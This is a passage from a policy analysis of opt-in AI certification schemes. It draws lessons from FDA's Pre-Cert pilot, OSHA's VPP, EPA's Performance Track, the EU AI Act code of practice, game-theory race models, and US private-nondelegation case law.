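- Reduced penalties: a company that breaks the rules pays a smaller fine because of safety work it had already done.

These are mostly procedural benefits. Their value depends on how heavy the burden was to begin with, as some invented figures show.

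| Benefit | Without a certificate | With a certificate | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster review | Six-month wait to sell a product that earns $5 million a month | Two-month wait | $20 million per product |
| Fewer inspections | 1-in-50 yearly chance of a visit that costs $50,000 | No routine visits | $1,000 a year |
| Lighter reporting | $600,000 audit report every year | The same report every two years | $300,000 a year |
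| Reduced penalty | 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million fine | Fine reduced by a fifth | $20,000 a year |

If the certificate cost $100,000 a year, the first and third benefits would easily pay for it. The other two would justify the expense only if the company also wanted the certificate for its reputation.

### Where there is a review to speed up

The first row of the table falls to zero if the company can sell its product without waiting for approval. American developers of general-purpose AI models can already release them without government approval, and even the compulsory checks in the federal FRONTIER Act would not make developers wait for permission. SB 813 and similar state bills may have offered help in court partly because the states had no approval process to shorten.

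Reviews do exist for some uses of AI. In the United States, the FDA must authorize many kinds of medical software before sale, including programs that use AI to find disease in scans. China requires providers of many public generative AI services to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The European Union's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, do not apply yet. They will require providers to complete a conformity assessment before sale to check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Providers can usually carry out this assessment themselves.

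A legislature could create an approval process for frontier models and offer certified developers a shorter one. Developers that could previously release models without approval would still be worse off, and would have good reason to regard the scheme as compulsory.

### FDA's plan to certify software companies

FDA's Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot is the closest American test of faster review for trusted software developers. The agency launched it in July 2017 because it thought its rules, which rest on a 1976 law, suited hardware better than software. FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) explains that hardware makers modify their devices every few months to years, while software developers modify theirs every few weeks to months. The agency wanted to examine the company first and then spend less time on each product.

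More than 100 companies expressed interest, and RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, put the number of applicants at 103. FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The agency considered each company's size, quality record, medical field and product risk, and it wanted a mix of start-ups and large companies. The nine agreed to show FDA how they developed, tested and maintained software, and to let its staff visit.

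FDA limited the pilot to nine participants for a legal reason. According to its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it imposes identical reporting requirements on ten or more people or companies. Stopping at nine avoided that process but left FDA with a very small sample.

Under the plan, FDA or an accredited outside body would carry out an "excellence appraisal" of each company, based on five principles:

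1. Product quality: the company develops, tests and maintains software to a high standard.
2. Patient safety: it treats safety as a critical factor in every decision.
3. Clinical responsibility: it evaluates products responsibly and attends to matters such as labeling and ease of use.
4. Cybersecurity responsibility: it protects its products and deals with security problems early.
5. Proactive culture: it monitors how products perform, finds out what users need, and learns from both.

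Companies could choose how to demonstrate these qualities. They could also define the business unit that FDA would appraise, which made sense for conglomerates but would have let them choose their best division.

A company that met all five principles would be placed at Level 1 if it had a limited record of delivering software, or Level 2 if it had a proven one. The company's level and the product's risk would determine the review. Software that diagnosed or treated a critical condition would get a streamlined review before its first release and before every major change, whatever the company's level. Software that only informed decisions about a minor condition would need no review. For some software between these extremes, a Level 1 company would need a streamlined review and a Level 2 company would need none. Minor changes would not need review, whatever the product's risk.

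In return for less review before sale, companies would monitor their products afterward and share the results. FDA listed events that might lead to a new appraisal of a company, such as recurring safety problems, a merger, a major reorganization, or a move into a new area of medicine.

### What the pilot tested

None of the nine companies received the planned benefit. FDA said in advance that it would not precertify any company during the 2019 tests, and every participating product went through ordinary review. The pilot could therefore show whether appraisals produced useful information, but not whether precertified companies would sell safer products or become careless.

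In the first test, FDA staff took applications that the agency had already reviewed and considered whether a summary of a company's appraisal could replace some of the software documents. They found that a summary worked best either as a short statement that the company was precertified, which reviewers would accept without further questions, or as a detailed report for them to study. Summaries of medium length raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a certificate that came with a few pages of general praise.

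The second test used new applications from volunteers. FDA compared the ordinary application with a mock one, which combined appraisal results with a streamlined review, to see whether the mock one gave it enough evidence to decide. For legal reasons, FDA used only the De Novo pathway, a route to market for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a companion document with the same main title, explains that a company would leave out of its De Novo application whatever FDA had already learned and filed during the appraisal.

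This arrangement produced few products to test, because only nine companies took part and most medical software doesn't use the De Novo pathway. According to FDA's archived page *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Program*, the agency later brought in the research organization MITRE to simulate how the appraisal, the choice of review, the streamlined review and the later monitoring would work together.

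During the appraisals, FDA learned more from data on how well a company's processes worked over time than from the company's written procedures. FDA staff collected 250 performance indicators and measures and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and restoring the old version). But the agency had deliberately started without fixed criteria so that it could learn what to measure, and the early appraisals were too vague to support a decision about a product. It also struggled to harmonize the information that different companies sent.

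FDA found that an appraisal could cover development practices that a company used for many products, so reviewers would not have to re-examine them for each product. Its most important conclusion for AI, however, is that an appraisal could not replace separate checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Those checks were especially valuable for riskier and newer devices. The agency could not yet identify even a group of low-risk devices for which the appraisal alone would be enough. For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be to certify its testing procedures once and still test each new model for dangerous capabilities.

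### Why FDA asked for a new law

FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and said the full plan was impractical under existing law. One obstacle was that the agency could not require participants to supply information beyond what the law already required. Participants volunteered a lot of information, but a permanent program could hardly depend on them doing so.

Under the De Novo pathway, FDA couldn't limit the benefit to the companies that had earned it. When FDA authorizes a new kind of device this way, it also sets "special controls", which are rules for that kind of device. Any manufacturer can then market a substantially equivalent device under the same rules. If FDA had authorized a precertified company's heart monitor partly because it trusted the company, it would have had to write controls that suited the pilot. A competitor that nobody had appraised could then have sold a similar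 monitor under those controls.

FDA concluded that Congress would have to create a new system, which could supplement the existing pathways. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who felt vindicated because he had warned early on that the agency lacked the power to carry out the plan. The five years of work might have produced more if FDA had asked Congress first, but it would then have had less evidence about what to ask for.

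### OSHA's exemption from routine inspections

Since 1982, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, has run the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), which recognize workplaces whose safety management goes beyond what the law requires. OSHA inspects these workplaces less often. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, remains the most detailed outside examination of the scheme.

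To join, a workplace needed a safety management system that was at least a year old and included management leadership and worker involvement, hazard analysis, hazard controls, and training. OSHA would reject a site that faced an open enforcement action or had been cited for a willful violation in the previous three years. The site's injury and illness rates also had to be below its industry's average for at least one of the three most recent years.

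Three to five OSHA staff then spent about four days at the site, interviewing workers and managers and checking its injury figures. Trained volunteers from other VPP workplaces could do part of this work. If the site passed, OSHA exempted it from routine inspections but still inspected after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. Sites in the top category, called Star, could stay as long as they passed a review every three to five years.

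An approval visit could take 12 to 20 days of staff time, which offset at least some of the work the exemption saved OSHA. The exemption may also have been worth little to many employers, because OSHA and the state agencies oversaw about 8.6 million workplaces and most could expect to go years without a routine inspection anyway. Employers gave other reasons for joining, including lower insurance premiums, higher productivity and fewer costly injuries.

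The program grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, partly because OSHA gave its regional offices yearly targets for new members. In fiscal year 2008 the target was 279 and the regions approved 230. Several regional administrators told GAO that it would be hard to expand further with their existing staff. Such targets give a certifier a reason to approve doubtful applicants and keep members that perform poorly, even if it is a government agency with no fees at stake.

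### What GAO found at the exempt workplaces

GAO examined all the VPP sites where OSHA had reported a death between January 2003 and August 2008. There were 30 sites and 32 deaths. OSHA's rules required its regional staff to consider whether each site should stay in the program, but the program's files contained no record that they had done so. GAO pieced together what happened from interviews and inspection records:

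| What happened after the death | Sites |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the program until the next scheduled review | 17 |
| Went on conditional status for a year | 5 |
| Withdrew voluntarily | 5 |
| Awaited the end of OSHA's investigation | 3 |

One of the 17 had three separate fatal accidents. Another received ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious, and kept its Star status. A death doesn't prove that a safety system is bad, because accidents can happen at careful workplaces. OSHA's failure was that it could not show it had checked whether the safety systems were bad.

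The injury figures were also unreliable. In 2007, 12 percent of sites had a three-year average above their industry's on at least one of the two rates OSHA used. One site reported a rate of 10.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in an industry that averaged 2.4. At 35 percent of the sampled sites for which GAO had data, the reported rates differed from those OSHA's reviewers recorded on their visits. One site had reported zero when the true figure was 1.7. In almost 80 percent of the cases GAO reviewed, regional staff had not obtained the approval needed to look at workers' medical records, so they could not check the figures properly.

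Some workers told GAO that managers used the program's injury limits to press them not to report injuries. This is a serious drawback of rewarding a good safety record, because a site can improve its record by hiding accidents as well as by preventing them. An AI developer that stood to lose a benefit after reporting an incident would also be tempted to hide it.

OSHA officials said the best evidence for the program was that members' injury rates were about 50 percent below their industries' averages. But sites needed low rates to join, which is the selection problem from the factory example. OSHA had not compared members with similar workplaces outside the program. It had paid the Gallup Organization to study the program's effects, but only 46 percent of participants answered the questionnaire, and GAO judged the study too flawed to rely on.

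OSHA accepted the recommendations. The U.S. Department of Labor announced an evaluation of the program, and in August 2009 OSHA's acting head ordered regional administrators to change how they ran it (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

BIC Magazine's *The future of OSHA's cooperative programs*, an advocacy column from early 2026, says the program still covers nearly 1,900 workplaces, somewhat fewer than in 2008. The column urges Congress to pass a bill that would make the program permanent and set a level of funding, so that it no longer depends on each administration's priorities. In June 2026, OSHA reorganized the entry requirements around the seven core elements of its general advice to employers, as Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026) reports. The participants' association welcomed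 the change, and EHS Today's *OSHA Realigns VPP Core Elements* (2026) reports that the association will continue to mentor sites. The change does not address GAO's main complaints, which were about checking and record-keeping.

OSHA also tried, on a much larger scale, to offer employers fewer inspections if they adopted safety programs, but a federal appeals court struck down the plan in 1999.

### EPA's Performance Track

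The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched a similar program, the National Environmental Performance Track, in 2000. A factory or other facility could join if it had an environmental management system and a good record of legal compliance, and promised to make measurable improvements. It also had to report its progress to the public every year.

Members received several of the benefits in the table at once. EPA gave them low priority for routine inspections and let some of them report less often under its air pollution rules. From 2004, members that produced large amounts of hazardous waste could generally store it on site for 180 days, rather than the 90 allowed other large producers, which saved them trips to a disposal site. The longer storage period was more than a procedural benefit because it changed a duty. EPA also publicized the members, and some may have valued the publicity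 more than the regulatory relief.

The program had more than 500 members at its height, a tiny share of the facilities EPA regulates. The agency closed it in 2009, soon after a change of administration. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash studied the program through facility visits and a large survey, and found that the evidence did not support EPA officials' claim that members were the country's top environmental performers. Members stood out more for their interest in dealing with government and their communities than for how little they polluted.

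This selection differs from the kind in the workplace studies. A company with an ordinary record may apply because it likes recognition and has staff who work well with officials, while a more private competitor with a better record stays away. Some leading AI companies likewise put far more effort than others into publishing safety documents and meeting policymakers. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of the keenest volunteers could end up scrutinizing other companies most closely just because they were less public.

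Performance Track's rewards were also small relative to what members had to do, which was to run a management system, make improvements and publish results. The regulatory rewards were modest because EPA could not excuse members from most legal requirements. A program like this will mostly attract facilities that can meet its conditions cheaply.

### Smaller penalties for health data security

In January 2021, Congress amended the HITECH Act, a 2009 law on electronic health records, to benefit hospitals, insurers and their contractors that had good data security. They receive the benefit only after something has gone wrong. If an organization can show that it had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months, the Department of Health and Human Services must consider this when it decides on fines, audits and settlements.

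Suppose hackers steal records from two hospitals, and the department finds that both broke its security rules. The first hospital has followed a NIST framework for two years, and the second adopted the same framework a month before the theft. The department must consider the first hospital's practices, which may lead to a smaller fine, an earlier and favorable end to an audit, or milder settlement terms. It doesn't have to consider the second hospital's practices, because they haven't been in place for 12 months. This rule stops companies from buying a security program after an attack to get lighter treatment.

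The amendment does not set the size of the discount, and the department could consider the first hospital's practices and still fine it in full. It also does not authorize the department to increase a fine because a company had no recognized practices, so companies are free to ignore the offer. They don't need a certificate to accept it, because they submit their own evidence when the department investigates.

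This arrangement costs the government little, and patients keep the same protection because the security rules still apply. It also avoids the main weakness of OSHA's exemption, because officials don't exempt any company from inspection in advance. But a company that thinks an investigation is unlikely has little reason to change its behavior for an uncertain discount on a fine it doesn't expect. The last row of the table indicates how small the incentive can be.

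A similar rule for AI could apply to the penalties in laws such as California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. A developer that had kept an effective assurance process for a year before a violation would have grounds for leniency. A legislature could require an outside certificate as proof, so that officials would not have to judge the process themselves during an investigation.

### Standards and codes under the EU AI Act

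The EU AI Act offers AI developers more regulatory benefits of this kind than any American law. For high-risk systems, the main one is a presumption of conformity. Regulators must presume that a system which follows a harmonized standard complies with the legal requirements that the standard covers. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes references to them in the EU's official journal. A provider may use other methods but must then show that they are good enough.

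For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, following the standards also changes who checks the product. A provider may assess its own system if it has applied the relevant harmonized standards in full. If it hasn't, or if no standards exist, the system must be examined by a notified body, an outside certifier approved by a national government. The benefit here is avoiding outside certification, whereas opt-in schemes usually reward developers for obtaining it. Providers can't use this option until the standards are ready, and the European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025.

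General-purpose models come under separate rules. Their developers can't yet rely on harmonized standards, so the Act lets them use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance in some other way. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, and a company that signs the Code and then ignores it gains nothing.

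Under its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission will concentrate on whether signatories are keeping to the Code. Developers that don't sign may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Commission will know less about how they work. Signatories therefore get a form of lower inspection priority, though the Commission can still investigate any of them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the voluntary code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Most leading Western developers therefore chose the code over proving compliance with the same law in their own way. SB 813 offered near-immunity in 2025 and still met opposition from technology trade groups. The comparison is imperfect, because signing a code is less demanding than passing an audit, but it suggests that a voluntary scheme attracts participants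 more easily when binding duties already exist and the scheme makes them simpler to meet.

### Lighter checks for "similarly safe or safer" models

The safety chapter of the Code applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Signatories must normally have these models tested by independent outside evaluators who meet the Code's qualifications. Signatories may skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model.

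The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment process, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must know enough about how that model was built and protected, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests of capability. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the new model could cause a disaster, and know of no difference in its design, behavior or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

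Suppose a developer releases a flagship model after full outside testing, and three months later produces a smaller, cheaper version that scores lower on every test. A second outside evaluation would probably find little, so exempting the smaller model saves money with little loss of safety. The developer's next flagship would almost certainly score higher and need the full process. The rule therefore makes better use of outside evaluators than a fixed annual schedule, because it directs them to the models where they are most likely to find something new.

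The rule has weak points. Developers decide for themselves whether they meet its conditions, and the last condition covers only differences they know about. A smaller model might refuse fewer dangerous requests than its predecessor, and a quick capability test would not reveal this. Developers can also use an older model as a reference even if it never went through the Code's process, as long as they have no reason to consider it dangerous.

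### Fines since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code of practice when it sets the amount but, like the HITECH amendment, does not specify a discount.

The Commission promised that during the Code's first year it would treat signatories still implementing their commitments as acting in good faith, and would help them comply. That informal grace period has ended. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so for now enforcement mainly concerns newer models.

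The powers are only two months old, so developers do not yet have a series of decisions from which to judge how much signing helps them. EU competition cases often take years to produce a fine, and AI Act cases could be just as slow. Signing will probably affect how many questions the Commission asks before it affects the size of penalties. The Commission will also have to decide whether a signatory that breaks its promises deserves any leniency. It could reasonably count a broken commitment against the company, since officials watched the company less closely because it had signed.

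### Rewards and penalties in a model race

These programs do not show whether it works better for a government to reward careful developers or to punish careless ones. Researchers have studied this question with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two teams for a large prize, such as dominance of an AI market.

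In each round, a team either takes safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost money and reduce the team's speed from *s* to 1. A team that ignores them runs a risk, *p*, of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. The teams split smaller earnings along the way, but these hardly matter when the prize is large and the race is short.

Suppose *s* is 1.5, *p* is 50 percent, and the prize is worth an average of 100 units per round to a safe team that wins alone. The table gives each team's average return, excluding the smaller earnings and the cost of precautions.

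| | If the rival is safe | If the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team gets | 50 | 0 |
| An unsafe team gets | 75 | 37.5 |

Two safe teams share the prize and get 50 each. An unsafe team beats a safe one to the prize. It gets there 1.5 times as fast but keeps the prize only half the time, so it averages 75. Two unsafe teams share that 75 and average 37.5 each. Each team does better by ignoring safety, whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both were safe.

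This conflict arises only at intermediate levels of risk. Two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent in the example. Above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent, the danger is great enough that safe behavior tends to win without intervention. Han and colleagues argue that intervention is needed only between these limits.

In the model, safe teams can then respond to what others do. A safe team can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can also reward another safe team by speeding it up, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Either response slows down the team that makes it.

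Punishment can work well in the middle zone. In one case, a safe team slows an unsafe team by as much as it slows itself, which is enough to stop both. Safe teams still make normal progress against each other, so the punishing strategy tends to win throughout the zone if the prize is large enough. In other conditions, punishment slows innovation that would have been worth the risk. Han and colleagues find that rewards avoid this problem in several scenarios and can make development faster while keeping it safe.

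Faster review rewards developers with speed, but a regulator can offer it only if its own process delays developers. Developers of general-purpose models in the United States don't have to wait for approval, so the government would need another way to help careful developers move faster, such as access to computing power or public contracts.

### Voluntary commitments in the same race

A later version, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to opt-in certification. The paper starts from the problem that a regulator who punishes all risky behavior needs to know how risky it is, because penalties do harm if the true risk is in the lowest zone. But nobody can measure the risk well early in a technology's life, and by the time they can, the technology may be too established to control.

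Their solution is to let two teams choose, before the race, whether to agree to take precautions in every round. A team that breaks the agreement faces a penalty from its rival or an outside institution. A team that refuses to agree can take risks without punishment. The researchers call this "honest" unsafe behavior, as opposed to the "dishonest" kind, in which a team makes the promise only to exploit a rival that keeps it. In their short races, this arrangement led to socially beneficial results in every zone, and the regulator did not need to know the risk in advance.

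The result supports designing opt-in schemes so that a developer loses more by cheating after it joins than by staying out. It is weaker evidence about the benefits that governments offer. In the model, a team gains from its promise because its rival makes the same promise, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A certified developer would get its legal benefit even if every competitor refused to join, so it might still feel pressure to cut corners to keep up.

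The models also leave out most of the people whom safety rules are meant to protect. A careless team loses its winnings in a disaster, but no bystanders are harmed, which is why, in the lowest zone, unsafe development can count as the better outcome for everyone. If a disaster also caused harm to the public worth several times the prize, the risk above which society should prefer precautions would be much lower than 33 percent.

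The models' numbers also don't come from real companies. Nobody has measured how much faster a frontier developer moves when it skips a safety test, or how likely a disaster then becomes, so a legislature can use the models to identify which quantities matter but not to determine whether a particular reward would be large enough. The models also assume that everyone learns after each round who took precautions, whereas a real scheme would need some way to identify the safe developers. OSHA had inspectors, injury records and a small group of members that had agreed to let it in, and it still kept workplaces in the program after deaths and serious violations.

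## The legal power to grant these benefits

A regulator needs the legal power to deliver a benefit before promising it. FDA ended its Pre-Cert pilot partly because it lacked that power, and a court struck down an OSHA program far larger than VPP. Whether an agency has the power depends largely on whose rights the benefit would change. An agency decides how to use its own staff and, within the range its statute allows, how severely to punish, so it can usually offer certified companies fewer inspections or smaller fines. It does not control an injured person's claim, a court's rules of evidence or another government's laws.

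| Benefit | Who can usually grant it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Later or fewer routine inspections | The agency | Any inspection schedule in the statute |
| An earlier place in the review queue | The agency | The legal test for approval stays the same |
| A smaller penalty | The agency | Any minimum in the statute |
| Sale without an approval that a statute requires | The legislature | An agency can waive approval only if a statute says so |
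| A limit on private lawsuits | The legislature | The state constitution |
| A presumption in private lawsuits | The legislature | Courts in other states may not apply it |
| Relief from state law | Congress, or an agency it has authorized | The federal constitution |

An agency can easily create benefits that depend on its discretion, and it can easily withdraw them. A 2011 federal appeals court opinion by Judge Wilkinson describes an example from the construction industry. OSHA issued safety standards for steel buildings in 2001 and soon afterward told employers it would not penalize violations of certain standards if the employers took different precautions. It withdrew the offer in April 2010. An AI developer could likewise spend a year earning a certificate to get such a benefit, then lose the benefit when a new administration arrived.

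An agency also can't speed up an approval process it has no authority to run. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law before federal agencies could require approval for AI models. They rely partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic or political importance.

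### OSHA's Cooperative Compliance Program

In November 1997 OSHA invited 12,000 employers with injury and illness rates at least double the national average to join a new program, according to Relias Media's *DOL defends partnership program in court*. More than 10,000 of them, or 87 percent, accepted.

In *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor* (1999), the D.C. Circuit reviewed an OSHA program that offered employers a lower chance of inspection. OSHA planned to put about 12,500 relatively dangerous workplaces on a "primary inspection list" and inspect every one of them thoroughly before the end of 1999. If an employer joined the program, OSHA would take its workplace off the list and cut the probability of an inspection by 70 to 90 percent.

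Members had to meet eight requirements, the most important of which was to run a comprehensive safety and health program that followed OSHA's 1989 guidelines. The employer had to inspect its own workplace regularly, investigate near misses, and give workers a way to complain without reprisal. It also had to deal with specific problems such as ergonomics and bloodborne infections. Besides obeying the law, members had to comply generally with voluntary standards, industry practices and their suppliers' safety recommendations.

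The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in February 1998, and the court suspended the program while it considered the case. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it, a process known as notice and comment. OSHA had skipped this step. It conceded that its directive was a rule, but claimed the exceptions for procedural rules and general statements of policy. It defended both claims largely by arguing that the program was voluntary, since an employer that declined would break no law and pay no fine.

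The court considered the directive's practical effect and called its voluntary form "but a veil for the threat it obscures". OSHA did not deny that an inspection could burden an employer as much as a fine, and the court noted that thorough inspections often last several weeks. OSHA also wrote in the directive that it wanted to "leverage" its limited resources. The court took this to mean that the agency was using its inspection power to get employers to adopt safety programs that no existing rule required.

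The exception for procedural rules covers rules about how people deal with an agency. The court held that OSHA's directive went further, because it would change the safety practices of thousands of employers and required more of members than the law did. The judges suggested that OSHA could have made a creditable argument that a narrower program was procedural, if it had only let employers inspect themselves in place of an equivalent official inspection. They cited an earlier case in which the court had treated a rule requiring financial institutions to hire private auditors as procedural.

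The exception for policy statements did not apply because they must leave officials free to decide individual cases. OSHA admitted that its plan left field inspectors no discretion, and it would inspect every employer that declined.

The court struck down the directive but allowed OSHA to issue it again after notice and comment. The court did not decide whether the planned inspections would have violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Judge Laurence Silberman dissented only because he thought the Chamber should have started in a lower court, but agreed with the majority about notice and comment. According to Relias Media's *OSHA program finally dies in federal court*, Secretary of Labor Alexis Herman said OSHA would continue to target inspections at the most dangerous workplaces.

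The ruling had implications for other agencies. Government Executive's *Court shoots down OSHA reform program* (1999) reported that EPA, FDA and the Fish and Wildlife Service had also tried to replace inspections with cooperative programs.

### When a program stops being voluntary

The decision still allows agencies to reward voluntary participation. OSHA lost because it had created much of the burden it then offered to reduce. It might have inspected some of the 12,500 workplaces anyway, but it did not claim it would have inspected them all.

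Suppose a factory had a 20 percent chance of a thorough inspection before the program began. If it declined to join, an inspection became certain. If it joined, the chance was 10 to 30 percent, roughly what it had been before, but the factory now had to pay for a safety program. The high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of how much employers liked the offer. Under OSHA's VPP, by contrast, a workplace that declines to join faces the same small chance of a routine inspection as before, and one that joins faces none.

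The extra duties mattered too. If a federal agency with power to audit AI developers announced that it would audit every developer without a private certificate, and the certificate required more testing than the law did, a court would probably treat the announcement like OSHA's directive. The agency would face less legal risk if the certificate covered only existing legal duties, if uncertified developers faced no more audits than before, and if officials could make exceptions. But a certificate that offered so little certainty would attract fewer developers.

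The agency could instead propose the scheme as a rule and take comments, though Mark and Scher warn that rulemaking may be too slow for AI. A legislature doesn't have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, so it could pass a law that heavily penalizes developers for staying out.

### Private bodies and government power

Most AI certification proposals give private bodies a large role in setting the standard, deciding who meets it, or both. The US Constitution limits this through the private nondelegation doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the federal government may use private help only if the private party works under an agency that has authority over it.

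The doctrine's leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal*, from 1936. A federal law let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate minimum wages and maximum hours that would also bind smaller producers. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it let companies regulate their competitors. A certifier controlled by two or three leading AI developers would raise the same concern if its standards bound their rivals.

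Opt-in certification avoids part of this problem because smaller developers can choose not to join. But under SB 813's March 2025 text, a private body's certificate would have defeated negligence claims by people injured by a model, even though they had never agreed to the certifier or its standards.

After *Carter Coal*, Congress rewrote the coal law so that boards of producers could propose minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

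In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, low-income people, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private nonprofit company projects the fund's expenses and adds up the revenue that carriers expect. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these figures to set what carriers must pay. In the first quarter of 2022, they had to pay 25.2 percent of their projected revenue.

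The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court held, by six votes to three, that it didn't matter how often the FCC changed the figures, because they "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". For AI, this suggests that a certifier's standards can survive a similar challenge even if the supervising agency approves nearly all of them.

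But the FCC has more control than that sentence suggests. It appoints the company's board, approves its budget, and reviews its decisions afresh when anyone asks. A court could easily distinguish the company, which may not make policy, from an AI certifier that constantly makes policy by deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### Who may punish a racehorse owner

The horseracing cases concern a private body with much broader powers. Under a 2020 federal law, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation, writes national rules on doping and racetrack safety for thoroughbred racing. The rules take effect only if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves them.

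At first the FTC could review only whether a rule was consistent with the law. When members of the public objected to rules about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choices. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that this put the private Authority above the FTC. Congress then let the FTC repeal, add to or modify the Authority's rules. The Fifth Circuit confirmed in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) that this change had solved the problem with rulemaking.

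The Fifth Circuit still found the Authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional, because the Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and go to court without the FTC's permission. The FTC can overturn a penalty later, but the court considered that too late. The Congressional Research Service explains that a penalty takes effect immediately unless an official suspends it, and that the accused may settle before any official has looked at the case.

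The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, upheld the law in 2023 and again in December 2025. It held that official review of each penalty was enough, at least in a challenge to the whole law. It also noted that the FTC could adopt a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before it acted. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) describes the Authority as proposing rules and helping the FTC enforce the law. Losing parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to step in, and their requests were still pending on September 8, 2026.

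Both appeals courts let private bodies draft rules if an agency can change them, so a federal AI certifier could probably write standards on the same condition. The courts disagree about whether a private decision against a particular company can take effect before an official approves it. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this dispute, because its IVOs would only report on developers and the Secretary of Commerce would decide on any suspension.

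A federal certificate that limited lawsuits would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because a private body's decision would immediately change what injured people could recover. Congress could reduce that risk by having the IVO recommend a certificate and a federal agency issue it.

### An attorney general who can only say yes or no

The private nondelegation doctrine covers delegations of federal power, so it would not have applied to SB 813, but states have their own versions. California courts generally ask whether the legislature settled the fundamental policy and gave enough direction and safeguards for carrying it out. The Texas Supreme Court examines delegations to private bodies more closely, using eight factors. The federal cases still help show where SB 813 was weak.

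The March 2025 text prohibited the attorney general from modifying an applicant's plan. That alone would probably not have made the scheme invalid, because an official who can reject a plan can also explain what would make it acceptable. The attorney general also had to decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", which left far more room for judgment than the FTC's original power over horseshoes.

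But the power to reject had a serious limit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee read the bill as requiring the attorney general to designate at least one certifier. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify, including itself. If only one had applied, the attorney general might have had to accept it even if its plan was poor. The FCC may approve its contractor's figures very freely, but no law requires it to.

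The attorney general would also have approved some plans before the standards existed. An applicant had to show an adequate plan "to develop measurable standards", but the bill did not require it to submit the finished standards for approval. The attorney general also had no role in individual certificates, each of which could end an injured person's claim. The main remedies were to revoke the certifier's designation on listed grounds, such as a systematic failure to follow its plan, or to let the designation expire after three years. Neither would have restored a claim that a certificate had already defeated. These remedies are much like the late review that the Fifth Circuit found inadequate.

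Three advocacy groups objected that the bill privatized government authority and gave the attorney general too little direction. The April amendments partly addressed these objections by requiring the attorney general to issue regulations with minimum requirements for plans and with conflict-of-interest rules, including disclosure of donors and certification income. The certifier would still have decided who got a certificate, but by then the certificate created only a rebuttable presumption.

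The enacted law offers little basis for a delegation challenge, at least where it concerns lawsuits, because a judge or jury decides how much weight to give an audit. The same is true in Connecticut, where the state also approves each IVO's standards.

### Lawsuits in other states

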